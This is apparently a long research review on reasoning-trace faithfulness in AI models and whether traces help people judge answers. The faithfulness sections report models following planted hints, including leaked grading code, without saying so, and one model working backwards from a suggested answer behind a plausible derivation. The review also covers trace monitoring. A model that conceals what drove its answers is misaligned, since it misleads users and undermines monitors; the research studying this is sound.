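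That may be a fair judgment about an exam, but it is no reason to doubt the answer. A whole number can be written as a product of primes in only one way, apart from the order, so if six primes multiply to the given number, no other set of primes can, however they were found. For example, suppose the task is to find two consecutive primes whose product is 323. The square root of 323 is just under 18, so the primes to try are 17 and 19, and multiplying them gives 323, which settles it. Ren and colleagues themselves accept testing candidates where that is the normal method and the check is conclusive, as this one is.

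In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it matched the figure, and stopped. The answer was right, but the model never showed that thallium carbonate (87%) and thallium nitrate (77%) do not fit. Another model had to find the longest tour through 1,038 points on a circle. It stated a formula as known, tried it on 4, 6 and 8 points, and then substituted 1,038. For someone who wants the truth, the important difference between these cases and the primes is how easily a wrong answer could have passed the same check. With the primes, no wrong answer could have passed if the arithmetic was right, but the chance may be considerable with the formula.

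The published figures for the contest and frontier problems allow a rough calculation of whether a proper method made a right answer more likely. For OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, the judges flagged 44% of right answers and about 62% of wrong ones, so the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 in favour of a right answer. For Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.7, they flagged 21% of each, so the ratio is almost exactly 1. Errors by the judges pull these ratios towards 1, and the judges were looking for missing derivations, not for mistakes in the derivations given. Even so, the fact that Claude had apparently used a proper method was almost no evidence that its answer was right.

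An experiment with stricter instructions supports the same conclusion. Ren and colleagues told three models to commit to a method in advance, label any guesses, and decline to answer if they could not give a rigorous derivation. The share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22% to 7%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Right answers fell from 41.5% of all problems to 33.3%. Of the problems they did answer, the models got 43% right, hardly better than before.

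### Signs of trouble in the trace

Comparing several solutions may be a better way to predict whether an answer is right than judging how a single solution looks. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues collected about 38,300 sets of five responses from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro, and tried to predict when the majority answer was wrong. The obvious method is to count how many of the five responses agree. Their method also used a language model to look for contradictions between the five traces.

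One example question concerned the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage-taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four responses answered American, and one gave the correct answer, Canadian. Counting votes would lead a reader to trust the wrong answer, but the traces contained conflicting information about who the actor was, and the new method flagged the problem.

Across all the data, adding the traces improved the F1 score by 5.1 percentage points on average. (F1 combines the share of wrong answers that a method catches with the share of its alarms that are justified.) The gain was largest, at 7.0 and 9.8 points, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In a closer look at GPT-4's answers to one of those sets, the method caught 68 errors that vote-counting had missed, but it also flagged 53 right answers that vote-counting had accepted. In seven of those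 53 cases, the traces differed only because there was more than one way to reach the right answer.

Methods like this may rely more on the answers than on the reasoning. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) introduces two tests for this. One replaces the final answer in every response with the correct one and leaves the reasoning unchanged. The other deletes the lines that state the answer. A detector that evaluates the reasoning should do about as well on both as it did on the original responses.

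A detector's AUC is the chance that it rates a wrong case as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing scores 50%. On hard science questions answered by Google's model Gemma 3, RACE, a recent detector that is supposed to assess reasoning, scored 59% without the answer lines and 24% with the true answers pasted in. At 24%, it usually rated the right case as more suspicious than the wrong one.

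Zollicoffer and colleagues then built a detector that counts question marks and hedging words, tracks the length of the steps, and compares the vocabulary of ten traces for the same question. It ignores the answer lines and does not try to follow the argument. The idea is that a model's reasoning settles down when it is on the right track and keeps wandering otherwise. With the true answers pasted in, the detector scored between 57% and 74% on the science questions, depending on the model, and between 67% and 80% on a set of competition mathematics problems. On a task about keeping track of swapped objects, its scores ranged from 45%, slightly worse than guessing, to 84%, depending on the model.

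Reasoning traces carry some information about whether an answer is correct, part of it in features as superficial as punctuation. This information is modest, varies from model to model, and comes mostly from comparing many traces, which an ordinary user with one reply cannot do. It may also be easy to lose, because training that rewards a confident tone would remove the hedges and question marks without removing the errors.

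### The dispute over what traces mean

Researchers disagree about how to interpret these findings, some rather heatedly. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that calling traces "reasoning" or "thinking" is wishful, has little evidence behind it and creates false confidence in the answers. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, also co-authored the iGSM study. He and his colleagues accept that writing a trace improves a model's answers, and they don't object to research into why. But they deny that the trace shows users how the model reached its answer.

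Their example is the "aha" that DeepSeek reported in the traces of its R1 models. When a person says "aha", something has just changed in that person's mind. After a model writes "aha", they argue, the only difference is that it has one more word to read. This is a good reason not to take the word at face value, but it does not show that nothing had changed, since the text before the "aha" also affects what the model computes.

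Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that traces may work like "mumblings", the words people mutter to jog their memory, whose content hardly matters as long as they help. He describes what a model does as approximate retrieval, something between pattern matching and reasoning. Part of the support for this view comes from *Beyond Semantics* (2025), an earlier study by his group, in which models trained on traces from unrelated mazes kept much of the benefit of training on valid ones. The study concluded that it is unwise to rely on traces to monitor models in safety-critical settings until there is better evidence that the traces correspond to what the model computes.

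The same group's iGSM results limit that argument. Models with unrelated traces did no better than models with none, and on the harder problems they scored barely higher than they would have by always answering 0. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that those problems need more successive steps than a model can carry out without writing them down. If the trace has to hold intermediate results, its content must matter, even when a checker would reject some of it.

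Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes nearly the opposite view. "The whole point is that the model is reasoning like a human would," he told Quanta. He dismissed much of the critical research as hardly scientific. In one well-known result, researchers at Apple found that reasoning models' performance collapsed on harder puzzles. Bubeck attributed this to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He thinks it is more productive to ask what the models can do than to argue about how they do it.

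He has a point about the evidence, much of which comes from small or outdated models, and the researchers Quanta interviewed all granted that such findings may not carry over to the newest systems. But the achievements of those systems show only that their conclusions can be right, which Kambhampati does not dispute, and not that the written steps are valid or that they led to the conclusions. The raw traces could help settle this, but OpenAI does not publish them.

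Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, is closer to Kambhampati's view but accepts more of Bubeck's practical attitude than he does. She told Quanta that reasoning models work better than their predecessors, although their reasoning text is not necessarily faithful and much of it can be removed without harm. She compares them to AlphaFold, Google's protein-structure prediction system, which biologists use without any readable account of its reasoning. That is good enough when someone can verify the result, but people will also rely on these models when nobody can check their answers, so Mitchell wants them to reach right answers for the right reasons.

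## Must an explanation describe how the answer was really reached?

Even a model that reaches right answers for the right reasons, as Mitchell wants, could write down different reasons. Researchers cannot compare a trace directly with the model's real reasoning, because the real process is an enormous amount of arithmetic that does not read as an argument. They therefore test faithfulness indirectly. They plant something that changes the answer and check whether the trace mentions it, damage the trace and see whether the answer changes, or measure the model's internal state while it writes.

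### Planting a hint

In an early test of this kind, published in 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B on new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Barez and colleagues note that the explanations never mentioned the position. Even *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a reply to this line of research, accepts that the result rules out the simplest picture, in which the question affects the answer only through the trace.

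In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted option, and checked whether the trace mentioned using the hint. The six hints included a user's remark, "I think the answer is (X)", a tag in the question's metadata, apparently leaked grading code, and a message about unauthorised access to the answer. According to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When models were trained with reinforcement learning to exploit such hints, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

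Richard Young, of the University of Nevada, ran a similar test on 12 open models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint changed the answer. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more, as models acknowledged 79% of hints about unauthorised access but only 36% of those claiming the model had given the same answer before.

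DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were blunter, that the model may have changed, and that the judge, another AI model, applied a broader standard for acknowledgement. The choice of judge can change the score greatly. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, one judge found an acknowledgement in 54% of the traces, while a keyword search backed by a panel of three other models found one in 97% of the same traces. Qwen3.5-27B ranked seventh of the twelve models by the first method and first by the second. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, takes such differences as evidence that faithfulness is not an objective property of a model that a single percentage can capture.

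The most recent results come from *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. An AI system reran the test on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, following a researcher's design. Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly used such hints any more, but every model in the rerun still followed some wrong hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed them comparatively often and rarely mentioned it. For the newest models, however, the judge could read only a summary of the trace, so some of them may have acknowledged the hint in a part that the summary left out.

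All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap was still 19 points after the researcher removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A reader may therefore be least likely to learn about a hint when it has led to a correct answer.

The Redwood rerun could not reproduce the figures for DeepSeek-R1 either. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the acknowledgement rate was close to the one Chen and colleagues published, but Claude Opus 4.8 found far more acknowledgements in the same traces. The judges disagreed, for example, about a question on an 87-year-old patient who refuses insulin. R1 argued at length that she was competent and that respecting her refusal, option C, seemed straightforward. But it answered B, a court-appointed guardian, which was the option the leaked grading code pointed to.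 Only Claude Opus 4.8 ruled that the trace acknowledged the hint.

People who see only the final reply learn even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched traces and replies for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where open models had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace contained such a word but the reply did not. In 0.5%, the reply contained one but the trace did not. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed a hint 819 times, and none of its replies in those cases contained such a word. The search probably overstates how often the traces refer to the hint, because its keywords included ordinary words such as "source" and "consistent", which a long trace may contain for other reasons. The replies contained few of the keywords, even the ordinary ones.

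### Editing the trace

A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's written steps to find out whether the model uses them at all. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text, or replaced it with dots.

In one example, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the trace and let the model continue. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%, so the written step clearly affected the answer.

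The trace's effect on the answer varied by task. The model's answers with and without the full trace differed more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the traces hardly affected accuracy, which counts against the idea that the model was hiding useful information in its choice of words. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their traces, perhaps because they could already answer without them.

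*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) reports a related pattern across languages. On knowledge tasks, inserted mistakes and rewording affected the answer more in languages with fewer resources, though the pattern was less consistent on reasoning tasks. This would make sense if models rely on written steps when a question is harder for them.

A step's influence also depends on its position in the trace. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) used damaged steps and measurements of the model's internal state to find where steps have the most influence, a point it calls the reasoning horizon. Young places this horizon 70% to 85% of the way through a trace.

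These tests can mislead in both directions. A model may have several routes to the same answer, so that when an edit blocks one, it uses another. The deleted step may then appear unused even though the model was relying on it. Barez and colleagues point out that an edited trace may also be so unlike anything the model would write that the answer changes for that reason alone. And a model that settles on an answer before writing can still correctly describe how it got there. Lanham and colleagues state that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful.

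### When the model settles on its answer

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied the internal activity of two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They trained a probe, a small program that predicts a model's final answer from that activity, and applied it throughout each trace. Another AI model, given only the text, identified when the trace had indicated an answer. If the probe can predict the answer long before the text indicates one, the model has probably settled on it without stating it in the trace.

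One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". Before R1 wrote anything, the probe predicted with more than 90% confidence that R1 would answer B. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. Another question was about what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 discussed the options. At step 38, R1 identified the difference between the two versions, and both the trace and the probe's prediction changed.

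The first pattern was typical of MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly test recall, and the second was typical of GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe and the reader improved as the trace went on. A gap near 0 between the two rates means the text kept pace with the model's internal state. For R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with a gap of 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

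They also examined the "aha" moments that Kambhampati and DeepSeek interpret differently. On MMLU, sudden realisations were about twice as common per step in traces where the probe was not confident throughout as in traces where it was. This suggests they are more than decoration, but it is a much weaker finding than the claim in the paper's summary that such turning points occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal beliefs shift. The realisations also did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction.

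Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine open models. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the model had internally settled on the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text. The two matched on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were steps written after the internal signal had stopped changing. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy practically unchanged, so the answers apparently did not depend on them.

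The 61.9% is not the share of honest steps. A model loses points if it works out an answer and states it two lines later, and a trace counts as having reached the right answer even if it only mentions that answer as a possibility. Boppana and colleagues found the closest match on hard questions, where the trace is most useful, but Li and colleagues found that models often benefited most from a trace on the tasks where the timing matched worst. The two studies used different models, tasks and measures, so it is too early to say that hard questions generally produce faithful traces.

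Knowing when a model settled on an answer does not explain how it got there. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a model's internal steps in a few cases, two of which Barez and colleagues describe. In one, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a suggestion that the answer was 4. The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, with an intermediate value of 0.8 that led to 4. Internally, it had worked backwards from 4, choosing 0.8 because it would give that answer.

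Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining something like a memorised table of approximate sums with a separate calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The sum was right, and the explanation described a correct way to add, but not the one the model had used.

### Is an incomplete account unfaithful?

Barez and colleagues conclude from such findings that a trace alone is not enough to explain a model's answer. They assess faithfulness by four criteria. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one could change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasons, not hidden ones. The account must be complete, meaning that it includes every critically important cause. The fourth criterion is soundness, which they do not strictly require.

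They doubt that better training will fully solve the problem, because a model processes many things in parallel while a trace is a single sequence of text. When asked for the square root of 144, a model may recall that 12 × 12 = 144, recognise a similar problem and carry out a calculation, all at the same time. The trace will probably describe only one of these.

Their survey of 1,000 papers suggests that the issue is most pressing where mistakes can do serious harm. Overall, 22% of the papers relied on traces being faithful, compared with 40% in medicine (14 of 35) and 38% in autonomous robotics (14 of 37). The samples from these two fields are small. The figures also show only that the medical papers' claims about why their systems give particular answers may be unfounded, not that the answers are wrong.

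Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They argued that hint tests confuse unfaithful explanations with incomplete ones, since any short explanation leaves things out. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80% of traces failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. But when they replaced those traces with three dots, the answer often changed again, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. In those cases, the trace had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

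To measure that effect, they gave the model the original question without the hint, together with a trace it had written under the hint's influence but which did not mention it:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given the trace written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given the trace written without it)

Both probabilities are for the question without the hint, so any difference must come from the trace. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the effect was measurable for all three models on all three sets of questions. Such an opinion can apparently change which considerations a model writes down, and these then help produce the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* likewise argues that such traces are often not pure rationalisation, and that models may leave out a hint because mentioning it would not help them answer.

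Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace would mention the professor rose to almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3, but stayed below 50% for the other two models. The chance hardly rose when the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares. The AI judge that looked for mentions of hints found only 31% of those that human readers found, but the results of the editing tests held when the researchers kept only traces without any hint-related words.

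Their objection is right about what the tests measure. A trace that leaves out a hint can still be part of how the model reached its answer. It may meet Barez and colleagues' criterion of dependence but not their criterion of completeness. For a reader, though, the missing hint may matter most, because the model would have answered differently without it. If one trace in 16 mentions the hint, that is little help to somebody who sees only one trace. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but consider any notable degree of unfaithfulness dangerous.

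A more practical reason not to dismiss traces is that they can help catch complicated misbehaviour even if they omit simple influences. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models on questions they could answer only with clues. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the trace almost always contained enough information for an automatic monitor to detect that use, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without reasoning, and so without leaving a sign, but it is harder to hide the use of a clue that takes several steps to work out.

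### When faithfulness matters

Suppose a prompt says that a professor believes 2,047 is not a prime number. The model would otherwise have called it prime, but it accepts the professor's view and then writes that 23 × 89 = 2,047. The trace fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the professor. But anyone can check the multiplication, which proves that 2,047 is not prime. A sound argument establishes its conclusion no matter how the model reached it, so a trace doesn't have to be faithful for its answer to be correct, or even for a reader to be justified in believing that answer.

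An accurate description of how the answer was reached is not sufficient either. Before step 38, R1's trace on the Python question matched its internal state fairly well, but its leading answer was wrong. If the model had stopped there, it would have given a wrong answer with a fairly faithful trace.

Many explanations fall between a proof and a bare opinion. Barez and colleagues mention a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation can still help a doctor check the diagnosis, though how much it helps depends on how far the facts settle the matter. If a blood test confirms the disease, the doctor no longer needs to know how the model reached the diagnosis. But if the symptoms fit three diseases and the model rates one as likelier "on balance", the doctor is relying on the model's judgment, and it matters whether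 that judgment came from the symptoms.

Suppose the doctor tells the model which disease she suspects and wants a second opinion. When the model assesses the case independently, it agrees with her 80% of the time if she is right and 10% of the time if she is wrong. If it always did this, its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of 8 and would raise her confidence from 50% to 89%. But suppose that in half of all cases, whether she is right or wrong, the model repeats her diagnosis and generates reasons for it. It then agrees 90% of the time if she is right and 55% if she is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.6, and its agreement raises her confidence from 50% to only 62%.

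If the traces were faithful, she could set aside the cases in which the model followed her, and agreement in the others would again have a ratio of 8. If the model admitted following her in only a quarter of those cases, roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints, agreement without an admission would have a ratio of 1.8. She would be counting her own opinion twice, and she could not tell this from the medical reasons in the trace.

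Faithfulness also matters to someone who wants to predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this directly on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model might judge whether a patient had heart disease and explain why. Other AI models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

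gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors that explanations remove, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.33. Across the 18 models, the gain ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own criteria. An explanation could pass this test without describing the computation, because a rule that the model's answers happen to follow is enough to predict the next answer.

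But in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicting models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, and explained that when the numbers were equal, its principle was not to intervene. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, which would again kill the men.

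A reader could not have spotted the problem from the first explanation, because the principle is respectable and the choice followed from it. Anyone planning to let a model decide many similar cases can check for this kind of failure by changing a detail that, according to the explanation, should not matter, and asking again.

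## Do people judge answers better when they can read the reasoning?

An explanation helps people judge answers if it raises the share of right answers they accept or lowers the share of wrong answers they accept (the false acceptance rate). If it raises both shares by about the same amount, it has only made people more inclined to agree.

Before reasoning models, AI explanations often failed to help people tell right answers from wrong ones. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the AI was right. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 hospital clinicians were asked to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time on their own, and advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered that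 by 11.3 percentage points. When they also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI, they were still 9.1 points below their unaided accuracy, and the 2.2-point difference could have been due to chance.

A heat map takes some skill to interpret. A trace is ordinary prose, so people might be expected to do better with it.

### Five versions of the same answer

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this on people who could follow an explanation but probably not solve the problem themselves. They recruited high-school graduates, about 25 for each version of the experiment, and showed them DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Four of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right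 and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either R1's full trace, a short summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against the answer. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "False trust" | Correct judgments |
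|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. In the trace group, people accepted 75 of every 100 right answers and 54 of every 100 wrong ones, so 42% of accepted answers were wrong (54 of 129). Unlike the false acceptance rate, this figure depends on how often the model is right. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had accepted answers at the same rates, false trust would have been 7%, even though people would have been no better at spotting errors.

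In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation. These results are milder than the study's conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and increase acceptance of right and wrong answers alike. The trace group also judged as accurately overall as the group that saw both sides, though Palod and colleagues present only the latter group's judgment as really improved.

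The statistical tests compare every other version with the two-sided one, but never the trace with the bare answer. People who saw both sides judged significantly more accurately, at the 5% level, than people who saw only the answer (p = .032). People who saw only the favourable argument accepted significantly more wrong answers than people who saw both sides (p = .017). The two-sided version did not significantly reduce false acceptances compared with the answer alone (p = .156). A rough calculation from the published percentages suggests that people who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer (about p = .03). That overstates the evidence, because it treats each person's four judgments about right answers as if they came from four different people. The trace may have helped a little, and there is no sign here that it made people accept more wrong answers.

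It did not turn them into good judges either. Guessing would give 50% correct judgments, and the best groups reached about 60%. Acceptance by someone in the trace group has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4 in favour of a right answer. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people who accepted and rejected answers at the trace group's rates would judge correctly in 72% of cases, while someone who accepted everything without reading would do so in 90%. (People who knew that the model was so reliable would probably reject fewer answers.)

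The results also varied with how well people knew the problem. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 59% of answers correctly with the trace and 47% with the answer alone. When they said they could solve it immediately, they judged 64% correctly with the trace and 80% with the answer alone. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible, because someone who already has an answer can simply compare it with the model's, and a long argument for a different answer could make them judge less accurately.

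### The feeling of having understood

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked whether the AI's reasoning had helped the participant understand how the model reached its answer. People said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83%, compared with 56.5% for the traces). But the model that wrote those arguments was given only the question and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, so the arguments contained no information about R1's reasoning.

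People accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, compared with 36% when they did not. Half of the answers were wrong, so 87% is far too high. People also judged answers somewhat less accurately when they found the trace helpful (56% against 67%). But they said whether the trace was helpful after judging the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had just accepted its conclusion.

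Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Persuasion Paradox*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which they had to choose the missing panel in a patterned grid of nine. The students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their choice each time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% after they saw the answer and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed after the answer (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

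Some of those explanations were heat maps and others were a few lines of text, and the results combine the two. The experiment had only 27 participants, so it could also have missed a small benefit. But it shows that an explanation can make people more confident without making them noticeably more accurate.

In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write step-by-step explanations of how each one works. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. Writing an explanation exposes gaps in the writer's understanding, but people can read a model's explanation without trying to write their own. In *PaperTrail* (2026), Martin-Boyle, Leckey and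 colleagues warn that even explanations with sources can leave people overestimating their understanding when they haven't checked the evidence.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *The Seductions of Clarity* (2021) that we use the feeling of clarity as a signal that we have thought about something enough. We need some such signal because we can't investigate everything, and this one often works. But an explanation can feel clear without giving us understanding, and then we stop looking when we should continue. On this account, a clear explanation of a wrong answer gives people reasons to believe the answer and also makes further checking seem unnecessary.

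Superficial features of an explanation, such as its length, can add to the effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of a model's answers when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. People's prior attitudes towards AI also matter. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that these attitudes are better than demographic characteristics at predicting how well people detect AI errors, and that people with more favourable attitudes tend to overrely on AI more.

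Readers also don't seem to notice whether an explanation is faithful. Palod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one response at a time rated responses with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with faithful ones.

### Explanations that can be checked

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that explanations often fail to improve decisions because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Spelling out the AI's reasoning does not help unless it serves that purpose. Suppose an AI says that the first train on Sunday leaves at 9:40. With a link to the timetable, a traveller can check this in seconds. An explanation that Sunday services usually start later and run less often may be accurate, and may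 even be how the AI arrived at 9:40, but it does not help the traveller tell whether the time is right.

Fok and Weld also argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, no matter what explanation is given. If so, the disappointing results of many experiments are due to the tasks as well as to badly designed explanations.

Two larger experiments by Cohen and colleagues allow a partial test. In both, the AI was right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 people. The first used visual puzzles again, with 100 participants. People without AI help got 24.6% right. Those who saw the AI's answer got 53.5%, and those who saw its answer and an explanation in words got 57.0%, still less than the AI's own 60%. A group that saw the probability the AI assigned to each option got 60.5%. The differences between the groups with AI help were not significant.

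The other experiment used questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with 80 participants. A typical question of this kind gives a short argument and asks, for instance, which of four statements would weaken it. This time the AI's explanations made a large difference:

| What people saw | Questions answered correctly | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers replaced by the right one |
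|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and experts' explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, people who read an AI's explanations did better on LSAT questions than the AI did. They followed the AI more often when it was right and corrected it more often when it was wrong. This is close to what Fok and Weld call complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. But no group in the study answered the questions without help, so it could not show that people did better with the AI than they would have alone.

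The contrast between the two tasks fits the theory fairly well. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, in words, so a reader can check an explanation against the text. The form of the explanation probably helped too. For the LSAT, Cohen and colleagues had the model write a sentence or two about each of the four options, so a reader could compare the reasons and notice that a rejected option fitted better. For the visual puzzles, the model wrote three or four lines in favour of its own choice, and readers had to match these to rows of shapes.

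Other differences between the experiments could also explain the result. The LSAT explanations came from GPT-5, while the puzzle explanations came from the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had trouble counting the shapes. In principle, anyone can check a claim about a visual puzzle, such as "each row has one more triangle than the last", so explanations that described the shapes correctly might have helped. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say which differences mattered. The theory also makes it hard to explain why readers gained much less from the experts' explanations, which they could check against the same text.

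Cohen and colleagues also weakened some of their claims when they revised the paper. The first version said that explanations "substantially suppress" people's ability to recover from the AI's errors in visual puzzles. People who read an explanation corrected the AI's wrong answers 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities. In the revised version, the differences in recovery are not statistically significant (p = .055). With 20 people per group and four wrong answers each, a real effect could easily fall short of significance, but the difference could also be due to chance. The LSAT recovery figures also call for some caution because the paper gives the same test statistic for recovery as for accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The gain in accuracy on the LSAT does not depend on that test.

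Palod and colleagues' results raise a different difficulty for Fok and Weld's theory. Palod and colleagues chose participants who could not verify the answers, yet those who saw the trace seem to have judged slightly better. The improvement may be due to chance. But verification can also be partial, and someone who could never solve an integral may still notice that a minus sign has disappeared between two lines. The result is compatible with the theory if the theory allows for such partial checks.

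### Sources and opposing arguments

Being able to check an answer helps only people who check it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) showing that people verify an answer only when the effort is low enough. A good explanation can lower that effort, for example by pointing to the relevant line in a timetable, but it can also make checking seem unnecessary.

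In *Show me the evidence*, a fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues (2026), non-experts judged whether claims were true and whether an AI's verdicts on them were right. They could easily open the evidence behind each verdict, and they consistently used it. When the AI also explained its verdict in words, they used the evidence less often, though they still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Readers are therefore most at risk when an explanation is wrong but seems sound, because nothing prompts them to open the evidence.

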